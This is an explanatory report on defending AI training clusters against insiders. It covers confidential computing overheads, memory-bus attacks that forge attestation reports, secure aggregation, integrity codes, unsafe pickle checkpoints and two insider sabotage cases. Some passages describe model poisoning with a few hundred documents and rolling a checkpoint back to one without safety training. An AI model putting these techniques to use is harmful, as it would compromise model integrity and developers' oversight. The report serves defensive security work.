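| Groups that may help the server | Random masks | Traffic to distribute them | Masked gradients sent |
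|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 TB | 1.0 TB | 1.2 TB |
| 1 | 1.2 TB | 1.2 TB | 1.2 TB |
| 3 | 2.0 TB | 2.0 TB | 1.2 TB |
| 4 | 3.1 TB | 3.1 TB | 1.2 TB |

Practical systems avoid most of this by giving each pair of machines a short secret seed, which both expand into the same long mask. The pair can agree on the seed with an ordinary key exchange, so almost nothing has to be distributed. The masks then protect the gradients only against attackers with limited computing power, and the machines must still generate masks as long as the gradients at every step.

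An all-reduce has no central server, because every node receives the sum. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) study this case for K nodes in *Information-Theoretic Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Passive Collusion Resilience*. For each number in the sum, every node must send at least one number to the others and hold at least one secret random number. The whole system needs K − 1 independent random numbers. For three nodes, a trusted service could draw random masks of 1 and 2 for the first two nodes and give the third −3, which is 2 modulo 5, so that the masks cancel in the sum. That takes two independent random numbers instead of three, but whoever controls the service can remove all the masks.

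Without a server, K nodes can protect their gradients from a node that colludes with at most K − 3 others. A node that colludes with K − 2 others knows every gradient except one, and can find that one by subtracting the rest from the sum. With three nodes, any two can expose the third's gradient. With six, a node and three accomplices learn only the sum of the other two gradients.

Masks can also hide gradients from equipment that adds them up on the way. Some network switches do this to reduce traffic. Ordinary end-to-end encryption prevents it because the switch needs to work with the numbers, but a switch can add masked numbers without learning what they hide. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Secure Distributed Linearly Separable Computation with Arbitrary Heterogeneous Data Assignment*, summarise the limits for a server connected to U relays, each serving V participants.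 Each link needs to carry only one number for each number in the sum, but a relay must collude with fewer than (U − 1)V participants. With three relays serving four participants each, that means fewer than eight. A relay helped by all eight participants outside its own group could calculate the total as the server does, and then the sum of its own group's gradients.

### Hospitals and training clusters

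Secure aggregation suits organisations that want to train a model together but don't trust each other with their data. For example, six hospitals might each keep patient records on their own machines. They have agreed to share the sum of their gradients but not the individual gradients, which may each cover only a few patients. Each hospital's machines are run by different administrators, so it is reasonable to assume that no more than three or four hospitals will collude.

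In a company's training cluster, the same administrators often have root on all the machines. They can read each gradient before the software masks it, so the assumption that only a limited number of parties collude doesn't fit them well. Someone with root on only one machine can't read the other groups' gradients before they are masked, so secure aggregation would hide those separate gradients from him. Network encryption can't do this, because it stops protecting the data once they reach his machine. But even with secure aggregation, he would still receive his machine's share of the summed gradient and could read its part of the updated model.

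Even this limited protection takes a lot of work, because the machines have to create new masks at every step. They still need to encrypt their connections. Yi and colleagues assume private channels between all participants, because anyone who intercepts the masks can remove them. Secure aggregation also can't hide the activations that pipeline parallelism sends from one machine to the next, since the receiving machine needs the actual values to continue the calculation.

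An operator who runs the whole cluster will therefore usually benefit more from encrypting traffic in the adapters and restricting root access than from secure aggregation. Even the five organisations behind Solar Open had no private gradients to hide from each other, because they shared one cluster and one collection of training text.

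## Can machines compute on data that their operators cannot read?

Encrypting disks and networks still leaves plaintext on the GPU machines, where anyone with root can read it. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by running the training software in memory that the machine's administrators can't read.

The training software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The physical machine, or host, runs a program called a hypervisor that starts and manages virtual machines. A hypervisor can normally read all their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. A training job would work as follows:

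1. The host starts the confidential virtual machine, and from then on the processor encrypts everything it writes to main memory.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key certified by the chip's maker. This signed report is called an attestation. The GPU produces one too.
3. The virtual machine sends both reports to the service that guards the data keys. The service checks the signatures and compares the hash with a list of approved software. It also checks that the report includes a random number it has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
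4. If everything matches, the service releases the checkpoint's data key in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
5. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted checkpoint and training text from storage, decrypts them inside its protected memory and starts training.
6. To save a checkpoint, it encrypts its part with a new data key before sending anything out. The host, the storage system and any node that later helps with a repair see only ciphertext.

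This stops someone with root on the host, but not someone who can log in to the virtual machine. The company therefore has to approve only software that doesn't let its staff log in. Someone still has to review the approved code carefully, because attestation shows only which software is running.

### Where data leave a chip

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a host with two Intel Xeon processors and eight Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPUs. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect the virtual machine, and Nvidia's confidential-computing mode extends the protection to the GPUs. Together they encrypt data at four boundaries.

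| Boundary | What crosses it | Measured cost of encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Processor to main memory | Training text and the software's working data | Not measured separately |
| Processor to GPU, over the PCIe connection | Training text, weights and checkpoints | Limits copying to about 10 GB/s per GPU |
| Command channel to the GPU | Instructions to start each computation | At least 12 microseconds per instruction |
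| GPU to GPU, over NVLink | Gradients and activations | 11–18% of the bandwidth for direct copies |

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so for each copy to the GPU, the driver encrypts the data and puts the ciphertext in ordinary memory, where the GPU can fetch it. Only about one processor core encrypts for each GPU at any time, so adding cores doesn't speed this up.

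Sources differ on what protects the GPU's own memory. Asad and Grunseid describe the data there as encrypted. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trust this memory because it is inside the GPU's package, where tampering is difficult.

### What protection costs on one machine

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of protection by running the same jobs on the same host and disks with protection on and off. The table shows how long one training step took. The second model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each token.

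| Model and number format | Unprotected | Protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

Their summary gives a training overhead of 10 to 13%, a range that excludes the 8-bit result. At that rate, a 55-day run like Solar Open's would take about six or seven days longer. Their main result, an overhead of 1 to 3%, applies only to running finished models with well-configured software. Without the right software changes, the overhead on a single GPU was 35 to 39%.

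Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs, but their figures don't fully support this. Encryption reduced the speed of an all-reduce from 185 to 156 GB per second, a 16% loss, although their table lists 10%. An all-reduce therefore takes 19% longer. A training step made up entirely of all-reduces would slow down by the same 19%, but the 8-bit run slowed by 24%. Very small messages between GPUs took about four times as long with encryption, which may explain some of the difference. The all-reduce test also used four GPUs rather than eight.

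Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. They say that they did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker, and they did not measure traffic between machines.

Engineers also lose detailed GPU profiling and some timing functions, which protected mode disables because they could leak data. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring and incident response among the obstacles to wider use, since staff can't inspect a protected program when something goes wrong. The paper draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security. Most current projects focus on running finished models, and the paper lists protecting training, including its intermediate checkpoints, as work still to be done.

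### How long would a checkpoint take?

The slow connection between GPU and processor matters most when the run saves a checkpoint. Asad and Grunseid didn't time a save, but their copying speed of about 10 GB per second per GPU is enough to estimate how long one takes.

| Data to copy | Per GPU | Time at 10 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open's 1,295 GB, from the 80 GPUs of one group | 16 GB | 1.6 s |
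| A 14 TB checkpoint, from 480 GPUs | 29 GB | 2.9 s |
| Everything a B200 can hold | 183 GB | 18 s |

All the GPUs can copy at once, so a machine should finish copying in about 18 seconds even if its GPU memory is full. Solar Open took that long just to write a checkpoint to its file server. The virtual machine must also encrypt the data again with the checkpoint's own key. One core can encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second, so keeping up with eight GPUs would take about six cores.

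These delays are negligible for a run that saves every two hours. They matter more for systems like ByteDance's, which saves the training state after every step, because a 1.6-second delay would be hard to hide within a step that lasts only a few seconds.

Loading a checkpoint may be slower. Asad and Grunseid report copying data to the GPU at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another, and they don't explain the difference. At the slower rate, filling a B200's memory would take 52 seconds, far less than the 31 minutes Solar Open typically needed to reload after a failure.

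Slow loading is a bigger problem for services that keep swapping models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) switched one H100, a GPU of the earlier Hopper generation, between three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The GPU handled 45–70% more requests without protection, mainly because it could load the models faster. A training job keeps its model in GPU memory, so this result is weak evidence of how much protection would slow training.

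### A study with much larger slowdowns

Lee and colleagues found much larger slowdowns in data-parallel training. With four GPUs, protection made a training step 8.68 times as long on average. For GPT-2 XL, an older language model, a step took 41.6 times as long. With eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times as long.

The reason is the number of separate encryptions and decryptions. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU passes pieces of its gradient to the next one in a circle. Four GPUs need three rounds to add up the pieces and three more to distribute the sums. In each round, every GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, so one all-reduce takes 12 operations per GPU. GPT-2 XL performs 142 all-reduces per step, or 1,704 operations per GPU.

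Training software splits the gradient this way so that it can send some pieces while still computing others. When Lee and colleagues used larger pieces, the number of transfers fell from 145 to 9. Each transfer took 1.6 times as long to encrypt and decrypt, but the total encryption time still fell by 90%. They report that the four-GPU run then took 3.03 times as long as without protection. This doesn't quite match their report that the change made the protected run 7.31 times faster, which would leave it taking 5.7 times as long as without protection.

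Lee and colleagues' hardware explains much of the difference from the Blackwell results. Nvidia had not released drivers that could protect several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, so they wrote their own encryption programs to imitate the protection. On a single H100, the imitation's results were within 16% of those with real protection for image models and differed by 1.3% on average for language models. But a single GPU doesn't exchange gradients, so this comparison couldn't check the gradient exchange, which caused most of the slowdown. Each GPU also trained GPT-2 XL on only one text at a time, which left little computation to overlap with communication.

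Asad and Grunseid measured Nvidia's actual link encryption, so their figures are the better guide to a machine with eight Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia later released a faster mode for Hopper, called Protected PCIe. It leaves the NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted, on the assumption that nobody can tap it, so it protects less against an insider who can open the machine.

### Protection across a rack

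Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system puts 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors in one rack. Nvidia says the system is in full production and that its confidential computing covers the whole rack. It calls this the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, the usual name for such a protected area. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) reports that the protection covers the processors, the GPUs and all the NVLink connections between them, and that every bus is encrypted.

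The change of processor is important because the previous generation of racks paired Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace processor, for which Nvidia lists no confidential-computing support. The Blackwell machine that Asad and Grunseid tested used Intel processors instead.

These are the manufacturer's claims. The independent measurements above cover eight GPUs of an earlier generation, and they don't test security even there.

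A Vera Rubin rack has about 20.7 TB of GPU memory, based on Nvidia's figure of 288 GB per GPU. The 14 TB training state of a trillion-parameter model would fit, with some room for activations. Each rack could then hold one copy of the model, and the traffic from splitting it across GPUs would stay inside the protected area. But a run as large as Llama 3's, which used about 16,000 GPUs, would fill more than 200 racks, and they would have to exchange gradients over InfiniBand or Ethernet.

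That exchange is still a problem for confidential computing. Training clusters normally get their speed by letting network adapters read GPU memory directly, but Nvidia's protected mode blocks this on the Blackwell machine. Data must instead go from the GPU to the processor, across the network to another processor, and then to the other GPU. The network between Solar Open's machines could carry 50 GB per second for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 10 GB per second between GPU and processor, and at that rate the detour would allow at most a fifth of the network's speed. Lee and colleagues also expected encryption by the processors to become the main bottleneck once training spread over several machines.

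A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), is meant to remove the detour by letting a confidential virtual machine include both the GPU and the network adapter in its protected area, so that they can exchange data directly. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and drivers were not yet available for their system. Vera supports PCIe 6, which Lee and colleagues say TDISP requires, but that alone doesn't show that the whole path works. A direct path matters more for Vera Rubin, because each Rubin GPU has network bandwidth of 200 GB per second, 20 times what the detour could carry on the Blackwell machine.

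Network adapters that encrypt traffic would protect it between racks. To lock out the host's administrator too, the adapters would have to receive their keys from the confidential virtual machine rather than the host.

### Someone who can open the machine

The main objection to confidential computing is that it doesn't reliably stop people with physical access. A server's main memory sits on removable modules, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protection by tampering with the modules or placing a small device between a module and its slot.

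| Attack | Published | Equipment cost | Systems affected | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | $10 | AMD | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under €50 | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 memory | Out of scope |
| WireTap | 2025 | Up to $1,000 | Intel, with DDR4 memory | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, with newer DDR5 memory | Out of scope |

The BadRAM figure comes from SecurityWeek, and the Battering RAM figure comes from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the research team works. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for Battering RAM and WireTap together. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research put the cost of watching memory traffic at around $170,000.

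WireTap and TEE.fail only read the traffic. They exploit a compromise Intel made to protect much larger amounts of memory. Its server processors always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without breaking the cipher, and can sometimes use them to work out a secret key.

Chuang and colleagues recovered an attestation key from an Intel machine that had all its security updates. Anyone with this key can sign reports that falsely identify an unprotected computer as protected. In tests, they also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting another computer's report while their own programs ran unprotected. A service that relied on such reports to release keys would send a model's data key to a machine whose owner could read everything.

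The attack requires control of the machine's operating system as well as physical access. Once the attacker has both, it takes about three minutes, according to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work, but they say their products were never meant to stop them. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against physical attackers and that it would not register the findings as vulnerabilities. It recommends an optional integrity check on newer processors for extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which interfere with memory. That check is unlikely to help against an attacker who only reads. Intel's position did not change after the later attack on DDR5 memory, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). The affected processors include the Xeon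 6 family, which Asad and Grunseid's machine uses.

AMD plans no fixes either, and gives the same reason in its replies to Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) and TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update, so they expect the weakness to last.

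### Which insiders does this leave?

The makers' position is reasonable if the people who run the data centre are trustworthy and only its software is at risk. It is less helpful to a company that buys confidential computing because it doesn't trust the operator. A cloud provider controls both the buildings and the host software, which is what TEE.fail requires. Confidential computing can protect a customer from a single administrator at the provider, but probably not from the provider itself.

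A developer can make the attack harder in its own cluster by having the key service accept only the individual chips the company owns, not every genuine chip of the right type. Otherwise, an insider could extract an attestation key from a similar server bought elsewhere, without touching the cluster. Intel says owners can prove during attestation which machines are theirs, and Chuang and colleagues report that some services are already introducing lists of approved processors.

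An insider would then have to tamper with one of the listed machines. A technician has physical access but usually doesn't control the operating system, while a system administrator may control the operating system but lack physical access. Two people could combine their access, and in a small team one person may have both kinds. Technicians also open machines for ordinary reasons, such as replacing failed parts, which gives an attacker an excuse to open one. KU Leuven names maintenance staff as possible attackers and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

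Weights in GPU memory are harder to reach this way because that memory has no removable modules. But the processor's memory holds the keys, the training text and parts of checkpoints on their way to storage. The attacks in the table were demonstrated on Intel and AMD processors, so they don't show whether Nvidia's Vera has the same weakness.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which an AMD processor derives its attestation key. The attack affects the EPYC Milan generation, which dates from 2021, so operators can avoid it by not accepting attestation reports from those chips. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in their research on TDX that a confidential virtual machine still shares a processor with the host. This sharing can leak secrets, for example through how long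 operations take. Lee and colleagues say that Nvidia excludes these indirect leaks from the protection it promises.

Despite these weaknesses, confidential computing would make it harder for insiders in a typical cluster to steal the model. Without it, anyone with root on a GPU machine can copy the model using ordinary commands. To get around it, the same person would have to exploit an unfixed flaw in the processor, physically tamper with the machine, or get harmful code approved.

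### Hardware that never releases the weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a stronger device, the secure weight module. Much as a hardware security module protects a key, it would store a model's weights in a tamper-resistant case and use them only inside it. Users could send a prompt and get an answer, but the module would have no command for reading out the weights.

The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. Its chip would perform only the fixed set of operations needed to run a model, and would store the weights in separate memory from prompts and answers. Because the chip would have so few functions, engineers might be able to prove parts of the design secure, which is impractical for an ordinary GPU.

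This module would be hard to build because it would need the power of a full GPU, while existing security modules contain fairly simple chips. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss below 10%. They cite leading firms' estimates that developing tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete module to take several years. Even a perfect module would leak some information through its answers, because an attacker who collects enough of them can train a similar model.

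The proposal is also of little use during training, because its weight memory can be written only once and training changes every weight at every step. The training cluster would have to produce the finished weights first, and its insiders could still try to copy a checkpoint before anyone loaded the model into a module. After loading it, a developer could delete the other copies, or at least their keys, which would protect the model from then on.

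### Computing on ciphertext

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting them, so the hardware does not have to be trusted. The encrypted erasure code described earlier does this for addition. Node 3 added the ciphertexts of a = 3 and b = 4 without being able to read a or b, and stored the result, 3. Someone with the key numbers, 4 and 2, can subtract both from the stored 3 to get 2, which is a + b modulo 5.

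Multiplication is harder. With the key numbers r and q, the product of the two ciphertexts is

(a + r)(b + q) = ab + aq + br + rq.

Suppose two values, a and b, are encrypted by adding secret keys r and q. Multiplying the encrypted values gives ab + aq + br + rq. The owner of the keys can calculate rq, but would need to know a and b to remove aq + br. This is a problem for training, which consists mostly of multiplications, because both the weights and the activations would have to stay encrypted.

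In 2009, Craig Gentry found the first method that allows any number of additions and multiplications on encrypted data. In his scheme and its successors, each ciphertext contains a little random noise, which grows with every multiplication. The software has to refresh the ciphertext before the noise prevents correct decryption, and refreshing takes a lot of computation. These methods also handle only additions and multiplications directly, so they must approximate the other functions a language model uses.

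Computing on such ciphertexts is typically thousands of times slower than computing on plain numbers, and often much slower than that. Even if it were only a thousand times slower, the 55-day Solar Open run would take about 150 years on the same machines. Special chips could shorten this, but they would have to be hundreds of times faster to bring it under six months. Homomorphic encryption is more practical for small tasks, such as adding up encrypted gradients from several hospitals.

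## What if the insider can also change data?

An insider can alter data that he can't read. In the earlier example of perfect secrecy, a node stores the secret 3 plus the random key 4, which is 2 modulo 5. If the insider adds 1, the stored number becomes 3, and when the owner later subtracts the key, she gets 4 instead of 3. The insider still knows nothing about the secret, but he has raised it by 1. Common ways of using AES have the same weakness unless the software adds a separate check, because flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted checkpoint.

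Secret sharing doesn't prevent this either. The four Shamir shares of the secret 3 were 2, 1, 0 and 4. If someone changes the first share to 3, a user who combines it with the second gets a slope of 1 − 3 = −2, which is 3 modulo 5, and a secret of 3 − 3 = 0.

### Poisoned text and old checkpoints

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A backdoor is a simple form of subversion in which the model behaves harmfully only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Sabotage is easier to notice because the model does worse on ordinary tests.

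They consider poisoned training data the main route for both. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At 1,000 words each, 250 documents take up about 1.6 MB, less than 1% of a 256 MB storage block, so someone who can write to a single node of plain training text has more than enough room. However, the largest model in that research had only about a hundredth as many parameters as a trillion-parameter model.

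An insider can also tamper with the checkpoint directly. Overwriting weights at random would probably ruin the model and attract attention. Replacing the current checkpoint with an older one is harder to spot, because the older file is genuine. If it dates from before the safety training, the company gets back a model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

### How repairs spread an error

A false symbol can also reach nodes that the insider doesn't control. Pawar and colleagues show this with the same four-node system as before. Any three nodes must be enough to recover the file, and two nodes hold each symbol. The system protects one bit, here a 0, by storing it as six identical symbols, x₁ to x₆.

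| Node | Symbols | Before the attack | After the attack and two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | x₁, x₄, x₅ | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | x₂, x₄, x₆ | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | x₃, x₅, x₆ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The insider changes all three symbols on node 1. When node 2 fails, its replacement copies the false x₁ from node 1. When node 3 fails, its replacement copies the false x₂. A user who then reads nodes 1, 2 and 3 sees five 1s and four 0s, so a majority vote gives the wrong bit.

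The user can still find the correct bit, because only one node is false. He leaves out each node's symbols in turn and checks whether the three remaining symbols agree. Without node 1's symbols, he has x₄, x₅ and x₆, which are all 0. The other three groups each contain two 1s and a 0. This method never gives a wrong answer, because one of the four groups contains no altered symbols and every other group shares a symbol with it. Each group therefore has at least one correct symbol, so if its symbols agree, they give the correct bit.

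### Resiliency capacity

Pawar and colleagues call the most data a system can still deliver correctly its *resiliency capacity*. The formula uses the same terms as the secrecy capacity. Against an omniscient adversary, who knows the whole file and alters b nodes, the capacity is at most

Σ min((d − i + 1)β, α), for i from 2b + 1 to k.

Against an adversary who knows only what he reads on ℓ nodes and alters b of them, the sum starts at b + 1.

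If the adversary is omniscient, each node he can alter removes two terms from the capacity sum. Suppose a user reads three nodes, one of which may be false. If node 1's data fit only one file and node 2's data fit only another, either node could be false, and only node 3 can show which. Node 3's data alone must therefore distinguish all possible files. An adversary with limited knowledge can't calculate false data that fit everything else, so users can identify and ignore his changes. He can still erase the data on the b nodes he controls, which removes b terms.

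In the four-node system the terms are 3, 2 and 1. One altered node reduces the capacity from six symbols to one if the adversary is omniscient, and to at most three otherwise. The one-symbol figure is exact because Pawar and colleagues prove that their code reaches the omniscient limit if 2b is less than k, all surviving nodes help with every repair, and each node stores everything it downloads.

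The three symbols are only an upper limit. Their proof for an adversary with limited knowledge also requires him to read fewer symbols than the file contains. Here he reads three symbols on his own node, and any three symbols of their code are enough to calculate a three-symbol file, so he would know everything. A system of five nodes, any three of which can recover the file, does meet the condition. Its terms are 4, 3 and 2, and the adversary reads four symbols. The code keeps five of the nine symbols safe from him, compared with two if he were omniscient.

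To catch the insider's changes, the code stores each symbol as a long packet of numbers, along with a product for every pair of packets. For example, the packets (1, 2) and (3, 4) have the product 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, which is 1 modulo 5. If the insider changes the first packet to (2, 2), the product becomes 14, which is 4 modulo 5, and the user notices. A change escapes notice only if it leaves the product the same. Since the insider hasn't read the second packet, he can only guess, and he succeeds one time in five. With 32-bit numbers, his chance is about one in four billion.

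The insider must not see the stored products, or he could calculate a change to the data that leaves them the same. Pawar and colleagues hide the products with a variant of their perfect-secrecy code. This takes little space because the number of products doesn't grow with packet length.

The next table shows the total storage needed for the 14 TB checkpoint, calculated from the formulas. An MBR code with 15 helpers spreads the checkpoint across 16 nodes, any ten of which can recover it. The last column assumes that the adversary reads only the nodes he alters.

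| Nodes altered | Omniscient adversary | Adversary with limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 TB | 32 TB |
| 1 | 44.2 TB | 37.3 TB |
| 2 | 65.9 TB | 44.2 TB |
| 3 | 112 TB | 53.3 TB |
| 4 | 258 TB | At least 65.9 TB |
| 5 | Impossible | At least 84 TB |

The proof no longer covers the last column once the adversary reads four or more nodes. An adversary who reads four nodes sees 54 symbols, but under the limit the file can be at most 51 symbols.

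Computation is also an obstacle, because the user's software may have to try every possible set of b altered nodes. There are 1,820 possible sets for four altered nodes out of 16, and about 10²³ for ten out of 1,000.

A user who has recovered the file knows which symbols were false and can report them. Suppose the insider altered only x₁, and node 2 has since copied it. Both copies are now false, so the operators can't tell whether the error started on node 1 or node 2, and they have to discard both. Pawar and colleagues say that, in general, no more than 2b nodes will be suspect, although they only sketch the argument. Some of these may be nodes the insider never tampered with.

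### Hashes, tags and signatures

Ordinary cryptography gives the same protection with much less storage. Suppose the 16 nodes use a plain Reed–Solomon code, which takes 22.4 TB, and the operators keep a 32-byte hash of each node's content where the insider can't change it. Users discard any content that doesn't match its hash, so they can still recover the data if up to six nodes hold false content. Pawar and colleagues can't rely on this, because their adversary has unlimited computing power and could find false content with the right hash.

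Hashes can also stop a repair from spreading errors. In a simple Reed–Solomon repair, the replacement downloads the helpers' full content and can check each piece. With an MSR code, the helpers send sums that have no stored hashes, so the replacement can check only its finished content. If that is wrong, it can't tell which helper sent false data.

A hash tree lets software check one part of a large file. The software hashes every block, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. To check one of the 55,000 blocks in a 14 TB checkpoint against the root, a GPU machine needs the block and 16 other hashes, which total 512 bytes.

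All this depends on keeping the hash or the root safe. An insider who can change both a file and its hash can calculate a new hash to match the altered file. An authentication tag prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation. Suppose the key is the pair of numbers 2 and 4, and the message is 3. The tag is 2 × 3 + 4 = 10, which is 0 modulo 5. An insider who knows the message and the tag but not the key wants to change the message to 4. He now needs the tag 2 × 4 + 4 = 12, which is 2 modulo 5. From what he knows, all five possible tags are equally likely, so he has to guess. Real tags typically have 16 bytes, which makes guessing impractical.

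Any machine that can check a tag has the key, so it can also forge tags. In a training cluster, that would include every GPU machine that loads checkpoints. Digital signatures avoid this by using two keys, a private one to sign and a public one to check. The GPU machines then need only the public key to load a checkpoint, though the machine that saves a checkpoint still needs a way to get it signed.

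None of these checks detects a rollback, because an old checkpoint still has a valid signature. To prevent rollbacks, the software can sign a version number with each checkpoint and keep the latest number in a counter that can't go backwards, such as one in a hardware security module. Operators sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint when training goes wrong, so they also need a way to approve exceptions.

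An append-only log records every save and approval. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry changes all the later hashes. If someone outside the team keeps a copy of the latest hash, the insider can't rewrite the history unnoticed.

| Method | What it detects | If the insider holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Hash or hash tree with a protected root | Any change | There is no key; it fails if he can replace the root |
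| Authentication tag | Changes by anyone without the key | Fails |
| Signed hash | Changes by anyone without the private key | Fails |
| Signed version number and counter | Old checkpoints | Fails, because he can sign an old checkpoint with a new number |
| Append-only log with outside copies | Changes to past entries | Still protects past entries, but he can add false ones |

As with data keys, a security module stops the insider from copying the signing key, but not from using it if his account has permission.

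Training data can sit on disk for months before anyone reads it, so operators may want to check it in the meantime. Dafoe, Chen and Chen use random spot checks in *Hardware-assisted Secure Decentralized Cloud Storage via Self-audit and Self-repair*. If an insider has altered 1% of a large store's blocks, checking 460 random blocks finds at least one altered block with 99% probability. If the insider has altered one block in 55,000, the same check finds it less than 1% of the time. A few well-chosen changes can still destroy data. If any ten of a group's 16 pieces are needed to recover it, destroying seven makes the group unrecoverable. The design therefore uses a secret key to hide which pieces belong together.

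Dafoe and colleagues also use a property of solid-state drives, which write new data to a fresh location and erase the old version later. Their modified drive firmware keeps the old version until a check has passed, so the drive can restore it without help from other nodes. They assume the drive's firmware and the processor's protected memory are secure. The memory attacks on Intel and AMD processors make the second assumption doubtful if the insider can open the machine.

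### Checkpoints that run code

In some file formats, a false checkpoint can let an insider take over the machine that loads it. Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them. Loading a pickle file runs these instructions, which can call any function available on the machine.

AWS's managed tiered checkpointing uses pickle to load checkpoints from S3. In its security guidance, AWS warns that anyone who gains write access to the customer's storage area could plant a file that runs code when the service loads it. AWS therefore considers the storage area part of the cluster's "trust boundary". It advises customers to let only the training cluster's own accounts access the storage area, log how those accounts use it, and choose its name carefully so that nobody can hijack it.

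This flaw lets someone who can only write to storage read almost everything else. The insider's code would run on a GPU machine, where the weights and training text are unencrypted. Confidential computing wouldn't necessarily stop the insider, because attestation covers the software that starts the job, and the checkpoint is loaded later as data. Signing the checkpoint helps if the software checks the signature before opening the file.

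A safer format stores only numbers, with their names and dimensions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, uses one called Safetensors. An insider could still alter the numbers but could no longer use the file to run commands.

### The ByteDance intern

An intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used his ordinary access to interfere with training. According to 聯合新聞網's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, the company told its staff in November 2024 that he had written and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs that June and July. It said he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that the company sued him in Beijing, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

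The intern, Tian Keyu, at first denied it and blamed another intern, according to people at ByteDance. In October 2026, IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* relayed a Bloomberg report that the court had found Tian in breach of contract, ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and taken away all his wages. Tian now admits that he shut down a program another intern was running, and says he wanted to free computing power for other researchers. But according to am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, which covers the same interview, he wanted the computing power for himself.

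There is good evidence that Tian interfered with a colleague's training, and that a court held him liable for breach of contract. The court's finding and his admission don't confirm every detail of ByteDance's account. ByteDance said that rumours at the time of more than 8,000 GPUs and millions of dollars in losses were "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*. It said the interference affected one research project and none of its products or main language models. There is also an unconfirmed story that he planted code in a shared model, which made results fluctuate, and that engineers couldn't find the cause.

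Codes and signatures on stored data would not have helped here. If an authorised user changes the training code, the job produces a bad checkpoint and gives it a valid signature.

### 89 TB in 17 hours

A criminal case in Beijing shows how much damage an insider can do with an old password. *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet 星島頭條, reports that a company told its staff in the summer of 2024 to move their files to a new cluster and stop using the old one. In September, an engineer named Wang logged in to the old cluster with his existing password. He used full administrator rights to order the deletion of another department's files, then went home.

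Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later. By then the command had deleted 89 TB, including years of training material and models the company had developed. Wang said he had thought the files were useless, but prosecutors argued that he wanted space to run an acquaintance's model. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

An erasure code can't help in such a case, because the delete command is valid and every node carries it out. The company needed to close the old accounts and keep a backup that those accounts couldn't reach.

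### Proving how a model was trained

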